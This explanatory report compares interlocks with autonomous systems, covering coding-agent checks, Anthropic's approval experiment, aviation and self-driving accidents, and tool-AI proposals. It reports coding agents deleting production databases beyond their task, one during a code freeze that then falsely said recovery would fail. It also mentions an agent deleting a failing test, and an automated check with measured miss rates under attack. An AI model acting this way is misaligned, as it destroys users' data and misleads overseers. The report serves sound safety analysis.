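The researchers ran these linters after the fact. Requiring the code to pass a linter first could have stopped the Firecrawl bug before anyone used the function. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early coding agent with such a rule built in. Whenever the agent edited a file, a linter checked the result. If the edit introduced a serious error, such as faulty indentation, the system discarded the edit, showed the agent the error and prompted it to try again.

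The agent solved 18.0% of 300 test tasks with the linter and 15.0% without it. This difference of nine tasks could be due to chance, but it is plausible that the linter helped, because the agent often got stuck after a bad edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), from the same team, extended the check to JavaScript.

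A block is better suited to an agent than to a doctor, because the agent can't ignore it and a false alarm usually means only another attempt. But the block helps less when the agent makes fewer errors. In the earlier formula, the interlock prevents errors at a rate of edr, which shrinks as e falls. The *mini-swe-agent* project page on PyPI says that newer models no longer need many of the special tools and interfaces the SWE-agent team built in 2024. The team's simpler agent has only a basic command line and solves over 74% of tasks on a related test. Syntax checks matter less for such an agent, because its remaining mistakes are more likely to be in valid code that does the wrong thing.

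### Coding agents in firms

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling engineers' output with AI, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

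| | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer roughly doubled, but not all of the increase is clearly due to AI. A comparison of each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, measured against developers whose use had not changed, gave an estimated gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, so it could have come from better models or from something else at the company. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

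The company's pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. If the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32% over the same period, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. By then, AI had written around 90% of the pull requests, so in many cases one AI system was checking another, and two such systems may miss the same errors.

Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against a slower one. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed constant, three times as many changes would include three times as many faulty ones, and developers reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault.

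*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for those with signs of it was 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, so it seems to depend on who submits the code. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% later.

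### From code to finished software

More code doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

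| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, the output of that stage is

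(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Tripling the code without adding human effort raises output by about 24%, and unlimited code could raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the formula explains why a firm that has already automated coding gains little by automating it further and would gain more by reducing the human work that follows.

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

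Commits, releases and reversed changes don't measure the harm that an interlock is supposed to prevent, such as outages, stolen data or customers' losses. An agent that deletes a company's database barely affects any of these measures. Some harm also builds up slowly. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers as He and colleagues, examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Their code became about 9% more complex than that of comparable projects, and complexity slowed later development. Linter warnings did not rise significantly once the study allowed for the projects' larger size, so a linter alone would not have revealed the added complexity.

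The output figures from the field studies also combine developers who read every line an agent wrote with developers who let it work alone.

### How well people check an agent's work

When a person reviews an agent's code as a check on it, it matters how many errors the reviewer detects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. In two, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

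Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily found mistakes that caused a test to fail, so they may have trusted passing tests too much, a form of behavioural adaptation.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants' experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed. They spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 6 minutes on tasks where they missed it, so careful review can use up much of the time that an agent saves.

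Approving an agent's commands differs from reviewing finished code because the agent stops before an action to ask permission, often dozens of times in a session. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Clinicians experience the same alert fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear, so even a user who read it carefully might not have understood what it would do.

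According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate does not prove that users are careless, just as a 90% override rate does not prove that doctors ignore danger. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, which is stronger evidence of carelessness. Researchers have to show users dangerous commands to find out whether they detect them.

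### Anthropic's approval experiment

Anthropic ran this experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic check.

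The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which lets us calculate the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and auto mode both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The two therefore missed the same commands slightly more often than they would have if their misses were independent, and the testers helped least with the commands that auto mode missed.

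People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the vigilance decrement, but testers who got through that many prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, which could explain some of the decline.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic designed both the check and the comparison, and because it sells Claude Code, it benefits commercially if users agree to fewer approvals. The project was artificial, so a tester who approved a destructive command lost nothing. Developers might be more careful with their own code, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful too. Each person saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether everyone is careless most of the time or a few people are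 always careful.

The planted commands may also have been easier for auto mode to catch than a real agent's mistakes. Auto mode checks actions against the user's request, and a planted command is unrelated to the task, while a real mistake often looks like a reasonable next step. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In practice, most sessions run without a block. At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions include one.

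These limits make the exact figures unreliable outside the experiment, but they are unlikely to reverse the result, because people would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands as they did to match the check.

### Other evidence on approval

People scored much higher in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and booking travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

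| How the assistant got permission | Share of the seven actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 60% |
| A model approved some actions and asked the person about the rest | 54% |
| The person wrote rules in advance | 40% |

People probably did better here than in Anthropic's study because the prompts were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and seven were for actions people should have refused. It is much easier to stay vigilant when dangerous requests are that common. Whether people should have refused some of the seven is also a matter of opinion. For example, most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

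In the second group, the model caught all seven actions and referred them to the person, but people approved nearly half of them. Claude Code's auto mode instead blocks an action it detects as dangerous, and the agent has to look for another way. Yan's result suggests that whether a detector can block an action may matter as much as how well it detects danger. Writing rules in advance did not help much because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later.

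Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion as its experiment, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

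Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also found weaknesses in the check by attacking it with synthetic cases over two weeks. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the check's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### How an interlock allowed more autonomy

A coding agent with manual approval resembles partial automation. In auto mode, an interlock takes over the person's supervision. In this case, a better interlock made it reasonable to remove the person from most of the task rather than keep them in charge of it.

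Whether this reduces total harm depends on exposure. In the experiment, 86% of the dangerous commands got past the testers and 11% got past auto mode, so an agent in auto mode could propose almost eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than with the testers. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which is far below an eightfold increase, though the number of commands may have grown faster than the number of pull requests. Exposure will continue to grow as agents take on longer tasks.

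The benefit also depends on what the user did before. Someone who had switched off the prompts gains a check, while an expert who read every command carefully may lose protection by switching to auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice depends on people reading a few important requests more carefully than the testers read many routine ones. There is some evidence that they would. Users reject only 3% of Claude Code's requests to run individual commands, but 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval.

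## What accident investigations show about both designs

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's approval experiment never ran. Accident investigators study cases in which harm did happen, and use flight recorders, sensor logs and interviews to work out how. They can find causes that don't show up in an average, such as a car that detected a pedestrian but delayed braking for a second. But they can't give an accident rate, because their files don't count the flights or miles that ended safely, and they usually have no file on a crash that an interlock prevented.

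KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of a Boeing 737 MAX crash, cautions that the agency's reports "may be misleading if used for any other purpose" than improving aviation safety. Counting such reports to decide whether interlocks or autonomous systems fail more often would misuse them in this way. The accounts also vary in quality. Official investigators examined the aircraft accidents and Uber's crash, while most of what is known about the other failures comes from independent researchers, hired consultants or the companies involved.

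### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that lowers the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too high. Boeing added it to change how the aircraft handles near a stall, so it was not purely a safety device. But it resembled an interlock because it was normally inactive and acted briefly in the pilot's place when it detected a specified condition.

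In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) described how the original version could fail:

1. One faulty sensor reported a high angle of attack, and MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose.
2. The pilot raised the nose again with an electric trim switch. Releasing the switch reset MCAS.
3. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, because the false reading was still there. It moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, wherever the stabilizer already was.
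4. After several rounds, the stabilizer was so far out of position that the pilots could not hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair and differed from the right one by about 21 degrees. According to KNKT, the captain kept control for a while by countering each MCAS activation with enough trim, then handed over to the first officer without explaining that this was necessary. The next activation moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4 in eight seconds, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. The captain had held altitude with the trim above 5. Another activation and correction of the same size would have left it below 2. Limiting the size of each intervention therefore does not limit an interlock's total authority if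 it can keep intervening.

The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain noticed the stabilizer moving by itself and cut power to it with two switches. A few minutes later he turned the power back on, the movement returned almost at once, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. He didn't report using the switches, and the next crew didn't discuss the earlier problems before take-off.

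Pilots could therefore override MCAS, but to do so they had to recognise a system that neither their manuals nor their training mentioned. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and had not examined repeated false activations. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT thought that if the alert had worked, the earlier crew would probably have recorded it, which would have led engineers to check the sensor.

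After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer but let the aircraft keep flying. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after its left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right read 15.3. That crew did use the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS, but found that trimming by hand did not work. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and to stop while the pilots still have enough control to counter it. A separate monitor now shuts down erroneous stabilizer commands. The FAA also set a stricter standard than providing an override, requiring that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

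The second sensor makes MCAS less likely to activate falsely but more likely to be unavailable when needed. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading on 1 flight in 100,000. With one sensor, false activations can occur at that same rate. If both must agree, the rate falls to 1 in 10 billion, provided the failures are independent, but a disagreement disables MCAS on about 1 flight in 50,000. Boeing could accept this because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. An interlock that has to work every time, such as a shutdown in a radiation machine, needs the opposite arrangement, in which either sensor can trigger it.

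### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

TCAS detected the danger in time, alerting the Russian crew to the other aircraft 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, an air traffic controller in Zurich who had also noticed the conflict told the crew to descend. TCAS then commanded the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

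| | Russian jet | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow TCAS | Climbs | Descends | They separate |
| Both crews follow the controller | Descends | Stays level | They separate |
| What happened | Follows the controller and descends | Follows TCAS and descends | They collide |

Either set of instructions would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The German investigators criticised ambiguity in the international rules on how pilots should respond to TCAS, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Albright (2012), who writes for pilots, criticises the rules more strongly, noting that US regulations put TCAS ahead of the controller while the international ones did not specify which took priority. He also describes a near miss over Japan that had revealed the problem 17 months before the collision, when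 two airliners carrying 677 people passed within 35 feet of each other after a similar conflict.

The investigators recommended that pilots always follow TCAS and never manoeuvre against it, whatever a controller says, FlightGlobal reported. International procedures now give TCAS that priority. The investigators also recommended sending TCAS instructions automatically to the controller, who in this case did not know that TCAS had told the Russian crew to climb. They called for more staff at the Zurich centre and a backup to its telephone links.

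The operator's freedom to ignore the warning was a weakness in this case, although keeping the operator in control normally makes a warning seem safer than an intervention. The instruction to one aircraft was safe only if the other crew obeyed theirs.

### Safety checks in the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it placed a metal target between a much stronger beam and the patient. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient would get a massive overdose.

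Computing Cases' *System Safety* describes how the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed many of the hardware interlocks that had prevented overdoses on earlier models and gave their job to software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six people massive overdoses, and some of them died. In at least two cases, an operator had corrected the treatment settings so quickly that the machine was left set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons.

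The software of the Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same flaws, but its hardware interlocks mechanically prevented overdoses. Years of safe use could look like evidence that the software was sound. The better an interlock works, the less evidence there is of the errors it has been stopping, which makes it hard to judge whether removing it is safe. The Therac-25's checks also ran on the same computer as the treatment program, so a fault in that program could both cause an overdose and defeat the check, an extreme case of correlated failure.

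In 1987 the manufacturer of the Therac-25 announced a hardware circuit that measured the radiation and stopped the beam after a single pulse if the level was unsafe. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that this gave independent protection against many hardware failures and software errors. The circuit didn't have to identify the fault, because it measured the resulting radiation. A radiation machine also has a good safe state, since turning the beam off for a few minutes rarely hurts anyone.

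This account is less complete than those of the aircraft accidents. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the overdoses, and that only partial information exists about how the company developed and tested the software. About thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Such backups may no longer be independent.

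### An interlock with recorded saves

Accident files leave out the accidents that interlocks prevented, so these three cases make interlocks look worse than they are. The US Air Force has, however, counted the successes of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

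The system relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to pull the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Edwards Air Force Base reports that it activated and flew the recovery after a student pilot fainted from the force of a turn. The unconscious pilot could not have responded to a warning or used an override. The base also describes a fatal crash in 2001 that a test pilot there believed the system could have prevented if the aircraft had carried it.

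AFRL's count of saves also has weaknesses. A save is obvious when the pilot is unconscious in a dive, but harder to establish when the pilot might have pulled up a moment later. AFRL helped develop the system, and it doesn't report false recoveries or flying hours alongside the saves. It also says that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% figure is an estimate of the system's capability, and a dozen saves are too few to establish a rate that high.

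Testing provides better evidence that the recovery itself works. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights, with no failures. If those recoveries were typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would probably be below 1 in 550. But test pilots fly planned manoeuvres, and the terrain data may be better at a test range than elsewhere.

For a few seconds, this fighter interlock has more authority than MCAS had, because it takes over the whole flight path. Authority alone therefore does not explain the 737 crashes. The interlock acts when very little time remains and stops once the aircraft is clear, and pilots know the system and can override it. The original MCAS could act on one false reading when the aircraft was in no danger, and could start again as soon as the pilot had corrected its last action.

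### Uber's crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing end-to-end autonomy, but this car had an operator who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so in practice the system was partial automation. The car approached her at about 44 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

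| Seconds before impact | What the system detected and did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Lidar classifies her as a bicycle, with no predicted movement into the car's path |
| 1.5 | She is "other" again and partly in the lane, so the car plans to steer around her |
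| 1.2 | She is a bicycle in the car's path, and the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car's several kinds of sensor detected the pedestrian early enough. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

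Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the suppression began. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, not merely to reduce the speed of impact.

The limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. The system could decelerate at up to 7 m/s², but could increase its deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that starting to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, within those limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the faster increase that Uber later allowed, 20 m/s² each second, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Most of the time available for braking had already passed because the system had failed to predict the pedestrian's path earlier.

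The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off whenever the computer drove. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent one. The factory system could have served as the backup in a Simplex-like design, but the companies had not resolved which system's commands should take priority.

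Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the crash in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. In an independent test on a closed course, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. But in fleet data, the average reduction in crashes with pedestrians and other non-motorists was only about 9%, so results this good may not be typical.

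The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The system relied on the operator to handle emergencies but gave her little to do until one occurred, which is the arrangement Bainbridge had criticised in 1983.

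When testing resumed in December 2018, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had changed its radar frequency and set rules for which system's braking command took priority. It also removed the suppression, kept an object's history when its classification changed, put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result is weak evidence about faster roads.

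### Cruise's second movement

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

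After the taxi hit her, its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car had failed to detect where she was, which part of it had hit her, and its own position.

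Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in traffic may be hit from behind. In this case a person was under the car, so the safe state was to stay still. A driverless car needs information about its surroundings to choose between the two, and the collision may damage or block the sensors that provide it. A human driver might also have moved the car, but could have got out to look first.

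Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, 950 vehicles had versions that could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said one reason was that it had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Regulators often depend on operators for such details, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

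### Coding agents that deleted data

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the one customers use. The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of what followed.

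The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete data. Railway carried out the deletion after one call with no confirmation step. The whole event took nine seconds, and the deleted volume also held the backups.

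At least four barriers could have helped: a token restricted to domains, a confirmation step, a delay before deletion, or backups stored elsewhere. The confirmation step might have been the weakest, given how many dangerous commands people approved in Anthropic's experiment. Unlike the other interlocks described so far, a delay does not have to detect that a deletion is dangerous, because it makes every deletion reversible for a while. However, it requires some extra storage and keeps data longer when a customer wants it erased immediately.

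Railway recovered the data and extended its existing policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. No official body investigated the incident. Crane published what he called a written confession by the agent, but a language model's later explanation is not a reliable record of why it issued a command. The permissions and the missing confirmation step are firmer evidence because engineers can check them.

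Replit's coding agent failed in a similar way in July 2025. It deleted investor Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which could still change the database. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its recovery tools and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not alter live code. The separation prevents such a deletion even if the agent ignores its instructions.

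In December 2025, Amazon's Cost Explorer, which lets customers track their spending on its cloud, was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon disputes that Kiro caused the interruption. It blamed "user error", saying that someone had misconfigured the access controls and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action.

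Both explanations may be right. The permissions made a destructive action possible, and Kiro chose to take it, if the newspaper's sources are correct. Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which would be useful under either explanation.

### Causes across the cases

Some of the autonomous systems failed because they lacked a working interlock. Emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, and a delay on deletion would have protected PocketOS from its agent. But an interlock can also create danger, as MCAS did on the two 737s, whose passengers would have been safer with it switched off.

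After an accident, people can easily overestimate how much another check would have helped, because investigators know which danger it had to detect, while designers would have had to set it for every ordinary trip as well. Uber suppressed braking to avoid false alarms, and using two sensors makes MCAS less likely to act when it should. The more dependable changes gave one instruction clear priority, limited what a system could do, or made its actions reversible, none of which required better detection of danger.

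The table groups the causes by design. The number of entries is not a measure of how common each cause is.

| Cause | Interlocks | Autonomous systems and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | MCAS acted on one angle-of-attack sensor | Not a main cause in these cases; Uber's car had lidar, radar and cameras |
| Excess authority | MCAS could move the stabilizer repeatedly, beyond the pilots' ability to counter it | PocketOS's agent had a token that could delete production data; Replit's agent could change the database during a freeze; Amazon blamed access controls for the Kiro incident |
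| Disabled or missing check | The Therac-25 lacked earlier hardware interlocks; the sensor alert did not work on Lion Air's 737 | Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking and suppressed its own; Railway required no confirmation |
| No safe state, or failure to use it | The Therac-25 could have stopped its beam but did not detect the overdose | Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still; PocketOS's backups disappeared with the database |
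| Conflicting instructions | TCAS and the controller gave opposite instructions at Überlingen | Volvo's brake module could not choose between two systems' commands, so Uber disabled one |

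## Arguments that interlocks are easier to align

Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. An aligned system can still be unreliable. For example, a dose checker may miss a dangerous interaction because nobody entered it in the database, even though the checker was built for the right purpose. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work appears to pass is misaligned, even if it is very capable, because its user wanted working code.

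Aligning an interlock that applies fixed rules mostly means writing the right rules. Learned interlocks such as Codex's Auto-review are harder to align because their developers cannot tell from inspecting the model how it will judge a new case.

The claim that interlocks are easier to align combines five premises:

1. An interlock's goal is easier to specify than an agent's.
2. An interlock has few actions to choose from.
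3. It does not need to plan far ahead.
4. Its errors are easier to test for.
5. People keep the decision.

An interlock can satisfy some of these without the others. For example, emergency braking has a clear goal and few actions, but it does not leave the decision to the driver.

### Tool AI and later proposals

Much of the argument comes from a debate about AI that gives advice. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent. The relevant part of his critique, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its model. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to reject.

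Karnofsky described a tool AI as a program with two steps. It calculates which action would maximise a given quantity, based on a fixed set of data, and then reports that action with its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the steps, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report, and Karnofsky thought practically all modern software allowed this. He argued that a general AI in tool mode would be far safer than an agent because it would have no reason to trick its user.

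One objection to tool AI was that a tool has to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky, the main advocate of tool AI, replied that the tool could work from the data it had and report what further data would help. But even he expected people to let the tool skip review for a particular kind of request once they had seen such requests work as intended. Utah later adopted similar stages for AI prescriptions.

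Karnofsky's prediction that general AI would work as a tool by default fits the first chatbots well. But a language model's answer can be a command, and a short program that runs the command turns the tool into an agent. Eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, a commenter in the online discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* observed that developers were already making this change as fast as possible. The essayist Gwern had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would favour agents.

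A tool in Karnofsky's sense proposes an action and a person carries it out, so it is not an interlock. Later proposals include both tools and interlocks.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the picture of advanced AI as a single mind with a goal. He described an alternative, comprehensive AI services, in which many separate systems would together provide the same abilities, each doing a limited task such as designing a part or testing the design.

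The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025. It would learn to explain the world and answer questions about it, with no goals of its own. It could be used as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and rejects the action if that probability is too high.

"Guaranteed Safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, adds formal proof. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification in that model.

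Supporters of "bounded AI" want systems capable enough to deliver large benefits in one domain but not to cause a catastrophe outside it. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can do little else.

| Proposal | What the AI does | Who carries out the action | Is it an interlock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Ranks actions and explains the best one | A person | No, it gives advice |
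| AI services | Perform separate, limited tasks | Each service, within its task | No, though one service could check another |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Estimates the chance that an action will cause harm | Another AI | Yes |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Proposes actions for a verifier to check | The AI, if the check succeeds | The verifier is |
| Bounded AI | Works freely within one domain | The AI | No, it relies on limited ability |

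### Specifying what counts as harm

Software can check a rule such as "no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day" by comparing the dose with the limit. An agent that looks after a patient must weigh pain, side effects, cost and the patient's wishes, and nobody can write all of that down. A mistake in the narrow rule also does less damage. If someone sets the limit at 5 grams instead of 4, the software will let some overdoses through, but it won't start pursuing a different aim.

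This advantage comes from the domain, however, since pharmacologists knew which doses were dangerous before anyone built the interlock. Outside such domains, "prevent harm" is as broad a goal as any agent has. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, imagines an AI that looks for ways to prevent human suffering and returns two plans, curing all diseases and killing everyone. Both satisfy the literal request.

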